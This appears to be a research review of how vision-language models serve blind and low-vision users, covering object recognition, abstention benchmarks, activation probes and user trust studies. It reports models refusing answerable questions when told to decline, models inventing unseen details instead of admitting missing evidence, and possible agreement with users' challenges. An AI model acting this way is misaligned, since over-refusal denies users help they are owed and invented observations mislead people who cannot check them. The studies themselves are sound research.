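The video came from ORBIT, a collection of clips that blind and low-vision people recorded of objects in their homes. Some show an object alone, and others show it among other things. Like VizWiz photographs, the clips are often blurred or off-centre. Karamolegkou and colleagues used 1,036 of them, covering 92 kinds of object, from television remotes to Braille displays. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, compared each answer with the object's name and rated it from 1 to 3. The researchers converted the ratings to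 percentages, so a partly correct answer could earn some credit.

The seven models scored between 52.2% and 69.8% on 880 clips of general objects, but only between 20.8% and 44.2% on 156 clips of assistive objects. Every model scored at least 20 points lower on the assistive objects, where MiniCPM-V did best and VideoChat-Flash did worst. The gap between the two kinds of object is clear, but the ranking of the models is uncertain because, with only 156 clips, chance could shift a score by up to about eight points either way.

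Karamolegkou and colleagues attribute the gap to how rarely such objects appear in training data. That is plausible, since models tend to do badly on rare things, but the test doesn't rule out other causes, such as assistive objects being smaller or harder to film. Training a model on assistive objects and retesting it on both groups would help separate these explanations, because the gap should shrink if rarity is the main problem. The 2025 experiment included no such training, so its scores are only a baseline.

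### Judging space and guiding someone on foot

Karamolegkou and colleagues tested seven models with 882 questions about 98 ORBIT videos, some about what an object looks like and some about where it is. All seven did worse on location, with scores from 46.3% to 64.1%, compared with 56.0% to 78.2% for descriptions. When asked "Where are my keys?", a model answered "on mat". The expected answer was the corner of the doormat, next to a slipper. The model's answer was true, but the user would still have to feel over the whole mat to find the keys.

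In *Towards Blind and Low-Vision Accessibility of Lightweight VLMs and Custom LLM-Evals*, Baghel, Rathore and colleagues (2025) compared two sizes of SmolVLM2, with 500 million and 2.2 billion weights, on indoor and outdoor videos. They assessed how well each model's descriptions covered the information people need to get around. They also tried four kinds of prompt and ran both models on a smartphone. These comparisons can show whether a larger model or a better prompt helps, but not what training on navigation would add.

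For distance, Jiang and colleagues' experiment does involve training. They used 24,230 indoor images and tested the model on 654 others from the same collection. Their measure takes the difference between the true distance d and the estimate e at each of N points and computes

error = √( Σ(d − e)² / N )

Squaring the differences gives large errors more weight. If half the points were off by 10 cm and half by 54 cm, the average error would be 32 cm, but this measure would give 39 cm. @MODEL scored about 39 cm when it trained on distance alone. A stair is usually less than 20 cm high, so errors of this size could matter on a staircase. However, a model could misjudge the distance to the whole staircase and still see correctly that one step is farther away than another.

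Artificial staircases could be used to train a model to count the stairs that remain, the task that Aira's chief executive called too difficult for AI. The task has one correct answer, and the program that draws each staircase would record its number of steps. But a model trained on clear drawings of whole staircases might fail on real ones, just as the first Braille model failed on real paper. On real stairs, the count changes as the user climbs, the camera swings about, and a landing can hide the next flight.

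Developers have also kept tight limits on where people use these systems. Braille Monitor (2025), the magazine of the National Federation of the Blind, described the Aira and Google trial when only a small group of testers had access. Early uses included finding the way through airports and hotels. The companies excluded outdoor navigation for safety and because of the AI's technical limits. Double Tap's *AI with a Human Touch* describes the system as meant for short tasks, such as reading post or a hotel thermostat, with human interpreters handling complex navigation. These limits reflect what the companies thought safe to offer and do not measure what training can achieve.

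### Guiding the camera

On 1 October 2026, Google launched Guided Vision, a Gemini feature that helps blind users aim the camera. *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the model can ask the user to pan right, tilt down or step back if it needs a better view. Google's *Talk naturally with Gemini Live* describes these as audio cues for tasks such as reading a small label. An earlier version of Gemini Live highlighted objects on the phone's screen, which doesn't help users who can't see the screen.

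Recordings of Aira's human interpreters giving such instructions can serve as training material. Aira asked US customers for permission to share some of their call recordings with an AI company. People who tried the prototype also agreed, under Aira's *Project Astra Trusted Tester Terms of Service*, to share recordings of their sessions for training. According to SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, Aira contributed tens of thousands of hours of visual interpretation to the training of Gemini Live.

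A recording of this kind shows a badly aimed view, the interpreter's instruction and the view after the user moved the phone, so developers can see whether the instruction worked. Developers could also make simpler examples automatically. For example, if a program crops the left side off a photo of a label, the expected instruction is to move the camera left. But "step back" might work just as well, so a different instruction isn't necessarily wrong.

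SMARTmania reports that more than a thousand blind and low-vision members of Aira's testing group tried the model in everyday situations. Aira's engineers examined the problems the testers found and passed them on to Google. Lynette Frison, who is blind and led the group, found that some people wanted detailed descriptions and others wanted much shorter ones.

Training probably improved the camera guidance, but this evidence doesn't show by how much. Google gave no accuracy figures at the launch, according to ETV Bharat's *गाइडेड व्हिजन* (2026). Problem reports help developers find faults, but they don't give an error rate, especially when users can't see some of the errors. In a controlled test, researchers could give people Gemini with and without the extra training, in random order, and measure how often and how quickly they got a label fully into view.

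Digital Trends reports that Google warns against using Guided Vision for navigation and states that it is not a medical device, a mobility aid or a replacement for a cane. Good camera guidance would not remove the need for these limits, because a model can direct the user to a perfectly framed view of a kerb and still estimate its distance wrongly.

### What the successes have in common

Reading Braille and reading printed text are the clearest successes so far. Both tasks had many training examples, one correct answer per image, and labels that a program could produce. Some of the high scores also came from tests that closely resembled the training data. The other cases suggest that these conditions matter in different ways.

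Training on many examples helps, but the number needed varies widely. Llama's scores on drawn Braille levelled off after about 30,000 images, whereas @MODEL learned printed text from almost 16 million. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Llama could handle language and printed text before it saw any Braille. Even with many examples, a skill can get worse when the model learns others alongside it, as @MODEL's text reading did.

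A skill can improve with training even when it has no single correct answer. A photograph can have many good captions, yet @MODEL's captions improved when it trained on several tasks. Having one correct answer mainly makes progress easier to measure, because researchers don't have to decide whether a different answer is also acceptable. A skill with one correct answer can still be hard, as counting stairs shows.

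Automatic labels make large training sets easier to build. When a program draws a word or a Braille cell, the text it was given serves as the label, so nobody has to transcribe the image. People wrote the VizWiz captions and answers by hand, and each of those two training sets has fewer than 25,000 examples. Models can still learn from handmade labels, but collecting enough of them for a rare object or an unusual situation takes much more work. For a liquid level indicator, someone would have to film the device in many kitchens or build a realistic digital copy.

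A test close to the training data can make a model's learning look more general than it is, as happened with the first Braille model. The success of @MODEL on real-world text, and of the later Braille models on photographs, is stronger evidence of general learning because their training images were artificial. Researchers could use ORBIT to run a similar test for assistive objects, training a model on clips that show each object by itself and testing it on cluttered clips that other people filmed in other homes.

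## What do models do when the picture does not hold the answer?

Models usually answer anyway. Three groups of researchers tested this in 2025 and 2026. Almost every model answered more than half of the unanswerable questions unless the prompt mentioned uncertainty. Telling models to decline when the evidence is missing helps a lot, but some then also decline questions they could have answered.

The unanswerable questions in all three tests involve evidence gaps, where no viewer could answer from the picture. The tests provide much less information about knowledge gaps, where another viewer could answer but the model can't.

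### Things the camera did not show

Karamolegkou and colleagues wrote 294 questions that cannot be answered from the ORBIT videos, which blind and low-vision people filmed at home. In one, the user asks what is written on a parcel. The video doesn't show enough to tell, but a model replied "Amazon".

The seven models that had answered other questions about these videos scored between 7.7% and 17.7% on the unanswerable ones. LLaVA-Video scored lowest, although it had been the best at describing objects. A model can evidently be good at describing what is in a video and still fail to detect what is missing from it.

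Llama 3.3 70B again gave some credit for partly suitable replies, so these percentages are not exact counts of refusals. The expected answers may also have been too strict. The guidelines for writing the questions suggested asking whether some object was in the picture, and the expected answer was always that the video did not give enough information. If a video shows a whole table with no mug on it, "no" is a sensible answer to "Is there a mug on the table?", but it would not match the expected answer. For location questions, the same guidelines give "No" as the correct answer to a very similar question about mangoes next to a toy. The models may therefore have invented answers somewhat less often than the scores suggest, but Karamolegkou and colleagues do not report how many of the 294 questions ask whether an object is present.

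The researchers then told the models to reply "Not enough information" when the video didn't contain the answer. All seven improved on the unanswerable questions, but most stayed at or below 50%. MiniCPM-V-2.6 and Phi-3.5-Vision improved the most, but both also began giving that reply to answerable questions. A user of either model would hear fewer invented answers but would also lose some that the model used to get right.

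### Matched pairs of videos

Pairing each unanswerable question with an answerable twin makes it easier to see whether a model notices missing evidence. For *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) made 1,404 such pairs with MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each pair has a control, where a viewer can work out the answer, and a "void" version, where a single change makes the answer impossible to determine.

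In some void versions, an opaque wall hides the outcome, such as what happens when two objects collide. In others, the video stops too early, for example while a die is still tumbling, so nobody can tell which colour will land on top. The control video shows how the die lands. In the remaining pairs, only the question changes. The new question either asks for a detail that the video can't show or contains a false premise, such as a reference to a ball of a colour that doesn't exist.

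Pramono and colleagues gave the videos to 16 models: six of Google's Gemini models, five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, three of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models, and two small open models, Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B. Three language models then voted on whether each reply was an abstention. They counted "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" as an answer, although a user might find the warning useful. When a question offered two choices, they counted "neither" as an abstention, although it could be a factual claim.

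### A score for selective refusal

To penalise over-abstention as well as guessing, Pramono and colleagues combined three measurements:

score = accuracy × max(0, abstention recall − false abstention)

Accuracy is the share of control questions that the model answers correctly. Abstention recall is the share of void questions that it declines, and false abstention is the share of control questions that it declines. A model that never declines scores zero, because its abstention recall is zero. A model that declines 40% of questions at random also scores zero, because it declines 40% of both kinds and the two rates cancel out.

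GPT-5 Pro answered 72% of the control questions correctly, declined 18% of the void questions and declined 0.7% of the control questions. Its score is therefore about

0.72 × (0.18 − 0.007) = 0.125

The published score is 0.126 because the researchers calculated a score for each of four groups of videos and averaged them. These figures come from a first prompt that did not mention uncertainty. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with this prompt, at 0.292. It was less accurate than GPT-5 Pro, at 63%, but declined 49% of the void questions. GPT-5 Mini declined 3% and scored 0.018. When the researchers also asked for replies in a fixed format, with the analysis before the answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 54% and scored 0.328.

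The wording of the first prompt may have discouraged the models from declining to answer. It told them that they were part of a robot, that their output would inform its movements in real time, and that they should finish with a final answer.

Another version of the prompt also told the model to reply "I don't know" rather than guess if the evidence was insufficient. The best score rose to 0.568, achieved by Gemini 3.1 Pro on a low reasoning budget. It declined 86% of the void questions, up from 30%, while false abstention rose only from 1.5% to 4.9%. The score looks modest mainly because the model's accuracy was 71%, which would have limited its score to about 0.71 even with perfect abstention.

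The instruction caused more unnecessary refusals in small models than in large ones. Gemma 4 E4B's abstention recall rose from 43% to 76%, but its false abstention rate rose from 2.8% to 25.6%. When questions about an outcome hidden by a wall were paired with control questions that had no wall, it declined to answer 36% of the controls. MiniCPM-V and Phi-3.5-Vision, which refused too often on the ORBIT videos, are also small. A one-line instruction may therefore help less with a small model on a phone than with a large model on a server.

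The score also handles knowledge gaps poorly, because it counts every refusal on a control video as a false abstention, even if the model would otherwise have answered wrongly. On the control videos of tumbling dice, the models named the colour on top correctly only 25.5% of the time on average, compared with 16.7% for random guessing among six colours. They could barely read the dice, yet they declined only 1.8% of these questions. Little evidence is available on knowledge gaps, but this result suggests that models don't report them either. However, a model that replied "I can't make out the colour" would have scored lower than one that guessed.

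### Missing evidence and impossible questions

How often the models declined depended heavily on why the question was unanswerable. The table gives abstention recall under the first prompt, averaged across the 14 Gemini, Qwen and GPT-5 models.

| Why the question is unanswerable | Pairs | Abstention recall, % |
|---|---|---|
| The video stops before the outcome | 500 | 12 |
| A wall hides the outcome | 202 | 14 |
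| The question asks for a detail the video can't show | 202 | 27 |
| The question has a false premise | 450 | 48 |

The last row covers 450 of the 500 false-premise pairs. The models were four times as likely to decline a question with a false premise as one about a video that stopped too early, which matches the typical ratio that Pramono and colleagues report. They also report much larger ratios for some models, up to 197 for one version of GPT-5, but these are unreliable because a small change in a percentage near zero can change the ratio greatly. That version declined 14.6% of the false-premise questions and 0.1% of those about shortened videos. In another run in the same paper, it declined 6.1% of the questions about shortened videos, which lowers the ratio to about 2.4.

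A model can often detect a false premise from the wording alone, but to notice missing evidence, it has to compare what the question requires with what the video shows. Blind users mostly need the second ability, because a question like "What does this parcel say?" is reasonable even when the picture doesn't show the answer.

When the models failed to decline, they usually described things that weren't in the video, rather than just drawing a poor conclusion from what was there. Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 unsupported answers from each of six models, and between 87% and 99% of these answers included such invented observations. For someone who can't see the video, an invented observation is harder to question than an open guess, because it sounds like evidence for the answer.

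### Whether reasoning first helps

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which might help them notice that something is missing. In TRAPSBench, reasoning helped some models and not others. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 49% of the void questions with reasoning switched on and 34% with it off. But the reasoning version of the large Qwen3-VL model declined 29%, compared with 38% for the version without reasoning. GPT-5 declined 12% with no reasoning, 9% with a medium amount and 10% with a high amount.

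The Gemini comparison is cleaner because it uses one model with a setting switched on and off. The two Qwen models were trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the difference between them. In 24% of the chains of reasoning that Pramono and colleagues examined, the Qwen reasoning model expressed doubt but still gave a definite answer. They suggest that its training may have rewarded committed answers, but they did not test this. When the prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, the reasoning version declined to answer 74% of the time and the other version 66%. The reasoning version was therefore able to decline more often than it did under the first prompt.

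### Answering a question or judging it

TRAPSBench uses simulated balls and dice, which look nothing like a crowded kitchen shelf. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) introduces VAD-R, a benchmark of 1,852 questions about unedited photographs. The questions involve counting, reading text, describing objects and locating them, and half are unanswerable. In 52% of the unanswerable questions, the relevant part of the photograph is too small or lacks detail, and in 44% something hides it. Some questions have more than one kind of gap.

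A language model wrote the questions, and another checked the unanswerable ones against the photographs. A human expert examined 100 test questions and judged the labels and explanations correct for 93, wrong for six and borderline for one. The errors make the results slightly less precise but can't account for the large differences between models' behaviour under different prompts.

He and Chen tested 11 models on 300 questions in two ways. In the first test, they gave each model only the photograph and the question. In the second, they added another question before the original one: "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?" The model had to reply yes or no. The table shows the percentage of each kind of question that the models rejected, by declining to answer in the first test or replying "no" in the second.

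| Models | Unanswerable, answering directly | Unanswerable, asked to judge | Answerable, answering directly | Answerable, asked to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, average | 11.4 | 78.0 | 0 | 22.8 |
| Three closed models, average | 16.3 | 94.9 | 2.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open) | 22.0 | 86.0 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (closed) | 22.5 | 96.7 | 2.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (closed) | 11.9 | 89.4 | 0 | 9.9 |
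| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 14.6 | 98.7 | 3.3 | 61.6 |

The models rejected far more unanswerable questions when He and Chen asked for a judgement, but they also rejected many answerable ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the highest abstention recall in the table but is the least useful judge, because it also rejected most of the answerable questions. GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.8-27B were far more selective. A model that replied "no" to everything would reject 100% of both kinds, so the gap between the two percentages matters more than either one alone.

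How much the wrong rejections matter depends on how many questions are unanswerable. In VizWiz, roughly 29 of every 100 questions from blind users are. At the closed models' average rates, answering 100 such questions directly would produce about five correct refusals and one wrong one. Asking for a judgement first would produce about 28 correct refusals and 22 wrong ones. Users would then be told to take another photograph 50 times, including 22 times when the first was good enough. The models might have answered some of those 22 questions wrongly anyway, so not all of the 22 refusals would be over-abstentions.

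The rates on blind people's own photographs could be quite different. He and Chen deliberately kept questions whose wording did not give away whether they were answerable, which may make them harder to judge than everyday questions. The rates also varied with the subject of the question. When answering directly, all 11 models declined fewer than 13% of the unanswerable counting questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash declined 48% of the unanswerable questions about text and symbols, though that is only 10 of 21.

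The judging question is also limited because it is about what "a viewer" could answer. The right reply to a clear photograph of Braille is "yes", even from a model that can't read Braille. A model could therefore judge perfectly whether each picture holds the answer and still misread the label.

### The models behind these figures

The ORBIT results come from seven open models released in 2024, with 4 to 8 billion weights. The largest models in TRAPSBench are GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Qwen3-VL models with 235 billion weights. VAD-R includes two models released since mid-2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They are among the best in that test at declining without a hint, but still answered more than three-quarters of the unanswerable questions. Qwen3.8-27B declined 22.0% of them, no better than its predecessor Qwen3.6-27B, which declined 23.3%.

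The predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, may have scored 96.7% on the unanswerable questions partly because He and Chen had also used it to check the benchmark. They kept an unanswerable question only if this model confirmed that the photograph lacked the evidence.

Neither TRAPSBench nor VAD-R includes Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, which did well on photographs of Braille. They might decline to answer more often than the models tested. But the results so far give no reason to assume that models that read better are also better at declining, since LLaVA-Video was best at describing objects and worst at unanswerable questions.

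### How a benchmark can give the label away

A model can score well on unanswerable questions without comparing them with the picture. Researchers often make these questions by altering answerable ones, and the alteration can leave a trace. If every unanswerable question in a test contains the same odd phrase, a model can learn to decline whenever that phrase appears.

He and Chen looked for such leaks with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes its input. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B only the text of each question and trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the question was answerable. On a fair benchmark, this prediction should be nearly impossible without the picture.

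On MM-UPD, an established benchmark of unsolvable multiple-choice questions, the text-only probe was right 90% of the time. On the part of MM-UPD that removes the correct option from the list, it was right 99.8% of the time. TUBench, another benchmark, had a leak in its pictures. It makes some questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells, and a probe that received only the picture was right 99.7% of the time. On a third benchmark, UNK-VQA, the text-only probe did no better than always choosing the more common label.

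To reduce leaks in VAD-R, He and Chen trained a text-only probe on their candidate questions and kept roughly the third that were hardest for it to classify. On the finished test, a text-only probe was right 48.2% of the time and a picture-only probe 47.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. No obvious cue remains, though a different model might still use one that these probes missed.

TRAPSBench leaks its labels, because a wall appears only in the void videos and a model that has learned to look for it can identify them. Pramono and colleagues found that probes could separate void from control videos perfectly from the first layer of the network onwards, simply because the videos look different. The models' poor results still stand, since a leak can only make a test easier. But a model trained on such videos might learn to decline whenever it sees a wall.

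### Looking for the gap inside the model

Models answer unanswerable questions either because they fail to detect that the evidence is missing or because they detect this but it doesn't affect their reply. Both research teams used probes to find out which.

He and Chen took the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to write. For one layer of the network, let h be the list of activations for a question. They averaged h over the answerable training questions and over the unanswerable ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction d, and the point halfway between them is c. Each new question then gets the score

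z = (h − c) · d / σ

where σ is the typical spread of the scores in training. A positive score puts the question on the answerable side and a negative score on the unanswerable side.

They used AUROC to measure how well the scores separate the two kinds of question. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

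For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the AUROC was about 0.90. He and Chen calculated the direction from prompts that asked the model to judge whether a question was answerable, but it worked almost as well on activations from prompts that only asked for an answer. When answering directly, the model declined only 13.3% of the unanswerable test questions. The 7-billion-weight version had an AUROC of 0.94 and declined 18.5%. Both AUROC figures are slightly inflated because He and Chen chose the layer using the same questions on which they report the result.

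A probe that only detects walls would look perfect in TRAPSBench, so Pramono and colleagues trained each probe on one group of videos and tested it on another. For example, they trained a probe on pairs where a wall hides the outcome and tested it on pairs where the question has a false premise. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this combination gave an AUROC of 0.91, the highest of 12 combinations; the median was 0.83 and the lowest 0.57. They too used the test labels to pick the best layer for each combination.

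A probe might succeed just by detecting which questions the model declined to answer, so Pramono and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the void questions that the model had answered and their matching controls. The results fell only slightly, to between 0.51 and 0.88, so the activations differed even when the reply showed no doubt. The two small open models, Gemma and LLaVA, showed broadly the same pattern.

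### Changing the activations directly

A probe can find information that has no effect on the reply. To test for an effect, Pramono and colleagues used activation steering, which means altering the activations while the model runs. They averaged the activations at layer 20 of Qwen3-VL-8B over void videos and over control videos, and scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction v. At every step of the answer, they then replaced h with

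h + αv

where α sets the strength. A positive α moves the activations towards those typical of void videos, and a negative α moves them away. As with the probes, the direction came from one group of videos and the test from another.

The direction influences whether the model abstains. When the prompt allowed "I don't know", adding the direction at full strength made the model decline 54% of control questions instead of 11%, averaged over eight combinations. Subtracting it made the model decline 32% of void questions instead of 67%.

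When the prompt didn't mention uncertainty, adding the same direction raised Qwen's refusals of control questions only from 0% to 1%. Pramono and colleagues conclude that Qwen's signal is present under both prompts but that the ordinary prompt stops it from affecting the reply. This blockage is not a general property of VLMs, since LLaVA declined about half of the control questions under either prompt when the direction was added, and Gemma fell in between.

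The experiments also revealed no single direction for "unanswerable". A direction from videos with walls made Qwen decline 90% of the control questions about dice, seesaws and similar scenes, up from 18%. A direction from shortened videos worked well on those videos but raised refusals in the wall group only from 0% to 2%. The two directions were almost at right angles. Walls may produce a fairly general signal of missing evidence, while videos that stop early produce a signal specific to that situation.

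### What a successful probe shows

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information correlated with answerability, but that information could be about something else. In VAD-R, for example, many unanswerable questions concern tiny objects, so the probe may partly detect that an object is small. It would then be wrong about small objects that are still large enough to identify. The steering results are similarly ambiguous. Pramono and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could partly control a general tendency to hedge, and that a strong push may produce activations that never occur in normal use.

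An AUROC of 0.90 is less reliable than it sounds, too. Suppose the scores of answerable and unanswerable questions follow bell curves with the same spread, and a developer sets the threshold so that the model wrongly declines 5% of the answerable questions. The share of unanswerable questions it would catch is then

recall = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 1.645)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. With an AUROC of 0.90, recall is about 57%. With the TRAPSBench median of 0.83, it is about 38%. Either would be a clear improvement on models that decline 10% or 20%, but many unanswerable questions would still get an answer.

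Pramono and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in expression, not perception. The evidence partly supports this. The probes, the steering and the sharp effect of a single added instruction all suggest that models often have usable information about missing evidence but don't express it in their replies. Rep2Act, a training method built by He and Chen, is designed to use that information. But some probe results were weaker, so in many cases a model may not have detected that evidence was missing. If it hasn't, changing how it replies would not help.

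None of these studies trained a probe on knowledge gaps. For Braille, researchers could sort photographs into those a particular model transcribes correctly and those it misreads, then test whether the model's activations differ between the two groups. If they don't differ, the model has no internal signal it could use to warn the user when it reads "like to" as "cannot".

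## When does admitting ignorance matter more than higher accuracy?

Admitting ignorance matters more when a wrong answer would do much more harm than a right one would do good, and the user is unlikely to notice the mistake. This is usually true of reading a medicine label. For choosing socks, a user usually gains more from a model that is right more often.

The case for abstention depends partly on how well blind people can spot wrong answers. User studies show that they catch many, often with some ingenuity, but also believe fluent descriptions that are badly wrong.

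### How people check what they can't see

Alharbi and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 25 blind people and one person with low vision about apps such as Seeing AI. Many had learned an app's weaknesses by trying it on things they already knew. One used Be My AI in a familiar bar, and it listed brands that the bar didn't sell. Others relied on touch and hearing, such as by shaking a can to tell what was inside. One participant had Be My AI read the extension number off an office phone, called the number to check it, and found it was wrong when the call reached the school counsellor.

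All these checks need information from outside the picture. *More Than Just Access* (2026), another interview study, also found that checking was easiest when people already knew something about the content. Checking is therefore hardest when the content is unfamiliar, which is when people most need to judge an answer for themselves.

People also compare apps. When one of Alharbi and colleagues' participants photographed a room, one app mentioned a clock and another a hat. The disagreement showed that something was wrong, but not which app to believe. Two apps can also agree and both be wrong, if they misread a blurred label in the same way. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) builds on this habit and aims to make users more sceptical by showing them where several models' descriptions differ.

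Some errors are plausible enough that the user has no reason to check them. For example, the Seeing AI app read "10/01" on one participant's work document as a deadline of October 1st, when the date was January 10th.

*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the University of Maryland study of Be My AI, followed how 11 blind people checked the app's answers in daily life. They practised with it in a lab, used it on their own for ten days and then discussed what had happened. The study collected 418 interactions. When Be My AI gave "February 2024" as the expiry date on a bag of salad, the user knew the salad couldn't be that old. She might not have noticed a date that was wrong by a week. A few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing-machine knobs, which have complicated layouts and are hard to check.

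People take more care when more is at stake. Some of the Maryland participants asked a sighted person for help with medicines, and a participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) reported double-checking AI on medicine. But in that study, people often blamed their own lighting or camera work when something less important went wrong. A user who blames the photograph has no reason to trust the model less next time.

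Challenging a model does little to establish whether its answer is right. In *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), a diary study with six participants, one man often felt he had to challenge the AI and guide it to a correct answer. A Maryland participant who heard that a dog bed cost $699.90 asked whether the price was really $69.99. Be My AI gave correct information after challenges like this, but Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues could not tell whether it had checked the image again or merely agreed with the user. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants asked a question that suggested the right answer, but Be My AI kept describing a white cane as a hiking pole.

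### Why fluent descriptions win trust

In *Understanding Blind People’s Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) watched six blind people read 14 tweets with automatic picture captions. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers had warned the participants that some would be wrong and explained that phrases such as "I'm not really sure" showed how confident the algorithm was.

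In one tweet, Hillary Clinton wrote that some people think "our best days are behind us" and that "we" should prove them wrong. The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption tentatively described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reconciled the tweet with the caption by imagining an older man on the skateboard. She had told the researchers that she only half trusted the captions and normally checked pictures with her daughter before sharing them. Even so, she said she would probably have retweeted this one as a photo of a skateboarder.

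MacLeod and colleagues then tested the wording of warnings online with 100 blind and visually impaired people. Some read captions that stressed the chance of being right, such as "There's an 80% chance that's a cat", and others read captions that stressed the chance of error, such as "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat". When a caption didn't fit its tweet, people who read the error wording trusted it less (1.8 versus 2.0 on a three-point scale). They also rated these captions less helpful (3.4 versus 3.8 out of 5). The wording made no difference to trust when the caption fitted.

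This effect is desirable because it lowers trust mainly where something is already odd, but it is small. The comparison also appears to count four ratings from each person as if they came from four people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Warnings are also only as reliable as the confidence scores they are based on. One caption gave a 98% chance that a picture of an alligator on a golf course showed a horse in a green field.

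Captions have improved a great deal since then, and a modern model is less likely to mistakenly report a skateboarder in the image attached to a political tweet. Its remaining errors may be harder to catch because they fit the context better.

Xu and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem with early VLMs in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*. They collected long answers to 600 VizWiz questions from paid human describers and six models. Twenty blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people rated answers from the describers, GPT-4V and Gemini. Sighted raters, who had the picture, rated Gemini's answers as significantly less correct than the others, but blind and low-vision raters found answers from all three sources plausible, averaging 0.84 out of 1.

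In interviews, the blind and low-vision raters said detail made an answer seem more correct and expressions of uncertainty made it seem less correct. Gemini's answers were short, but people trusted them because they rarely expressed doubt. A developer who went by these ratings would have had little reason to make Gemini express uncertainty more often.

The form of a description, as well as its wording, can affect how much people trust it. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites an earlier system, ImageExplorer, which let blind people explore a picture by touch, layer by layer, instead of reading a single AI caption. People who used it became more sceptical of the AI's errors.

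### When an answer is worth the risk

A simple rule from decision theory shows when a model should answer. Let b be the benefit of a right answer, c the cost of a wrong one and d the cost of declining, all on the same scale. If the answer has a probability p of being right, answering is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average, and declining is worth −d. The model should answer if

pb − (1 − p)c > −d

which rearranges to

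p > (c − d) / (b + c)

For a medicine label, suppose that b = 1, c = 9 and d = 0. The threshold is 9/10, so the model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. For the colour of a sock, suppose that c is 0.5 and the other values are the same. The threshold is then 0.5/1.5, or one third. A model that is 80% likely to be right in both cases should name the colour of the sock but decline to read the label.

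These values are invented, and the real ones depend on the person and the situation. Odd socks matter more before a job interview than at home. Declining can also do more harm in some cases. If someone needs the medicine now and can't reach anyone, d might be 4 instead of 0, and the threshold for the label falls to (9 − 4)/10 = 0.5. The rule also needs a trustworthy estimate of p, which current models don't readily provide.

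### Two ways to improve the same model

As an illustration, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. One team raises its accuracy, so it gets 850 right and 150 wrong. Another team teaches it to decline some questions, so it gets 760 right, gets 100 wrong and declines 140. The table shows the total value of the answers for the two error costs used above, with b = 1 and d = 0.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined | Value if c = 0.5 | Value if c = 9 |
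|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 | 200 | 0 | 700 | −1,000 |
| More accurate | 850 | 150 | 0 | 775 | −500 |
| More cautious | 760 | 100 | 140 | 710 | −140 |

The cautious version is worth more than the accurate one if

760 − 100c > 850 − 150c

or 50c > 90, which means c > 1.8. Declining is therefore the better improvement only if an error costs more than 1.8 times the benefit of a right answer. If refusals also have a cost, the condition becomes c > 1.8 + 2.8d. With d = 0.5, an error would have to cost more than 3.2 times the benefit.

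At c = 9, even the cautious version does more harm than good, because only about 88% of the answers it gives are right, below the 90% threshold. Unless it declined more often, the user would do better to ask someone else every time.

The comparison depends heavily on how much each team achieves. If the first team had reached 900 right and 100 wrong, its version would be better however heavily errors are penalised, because it would make no more mistakes than the cautious version and give 140 more right answers. The second team's result is also hard to achieve. Its model avoids half of the original errors while giving up only 40 of the 800 right answers, or 5%. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for probes, that requires an AUROC of about 0.88. Some probes for missing evidence reach that level, but a model also makes mistakes when no evidence is missing.

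The arithmetic also shows why people who can't check an answer have more to gain from abstention. The average cost of an error depends on how often it goes unnoticed:

c = u × h + (1 − u) × r

Here u is the share of errors that the user misses, h is the harm from a missed error, and r is the smaller harm from an error that the user notices, mostly lost time. Suppose that h = 10 and r = 0.5, and that each version of the model makes the same errors for two users. The first can glance at the label and misses only 10% of errors, so the average harm per error is 1.45 and the more accurate version is better for them. The second can't see the label and misses 90%, so the average harm is 9.05 and the cautious version is better.

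For most everyday questions, accuracy may still matter more. In the Maryland diaries, 93% of interactions took place during leisure activities and 85% when the person wasn't in a hurry. If every question were either as harmless as the sock or as serious as the medicine label, the cautious version would be better only if more than about 15% were serious. But people may avoid asking an app serious questions because they don't trust it, so the diaries may understate the need for caution. An app could also avoid choosing between caution and accuracy by requiring more certainty for medicines than for socks.

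### What refusals and warnings cost

When a model declines to answer, the user goes without information that a sighted person could get by looking. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants described shopping at a small Mexican grocery and taking about six minutes to find a barcode, only for Seeing AI to respond that it couldn't recognise the product. The participant wanted to throw the phone out of the window, and called the experience inequitable and frustrating. If models decline more often on products and languages that are rare in their training data, the people who use those products and languages will get the most refusals.

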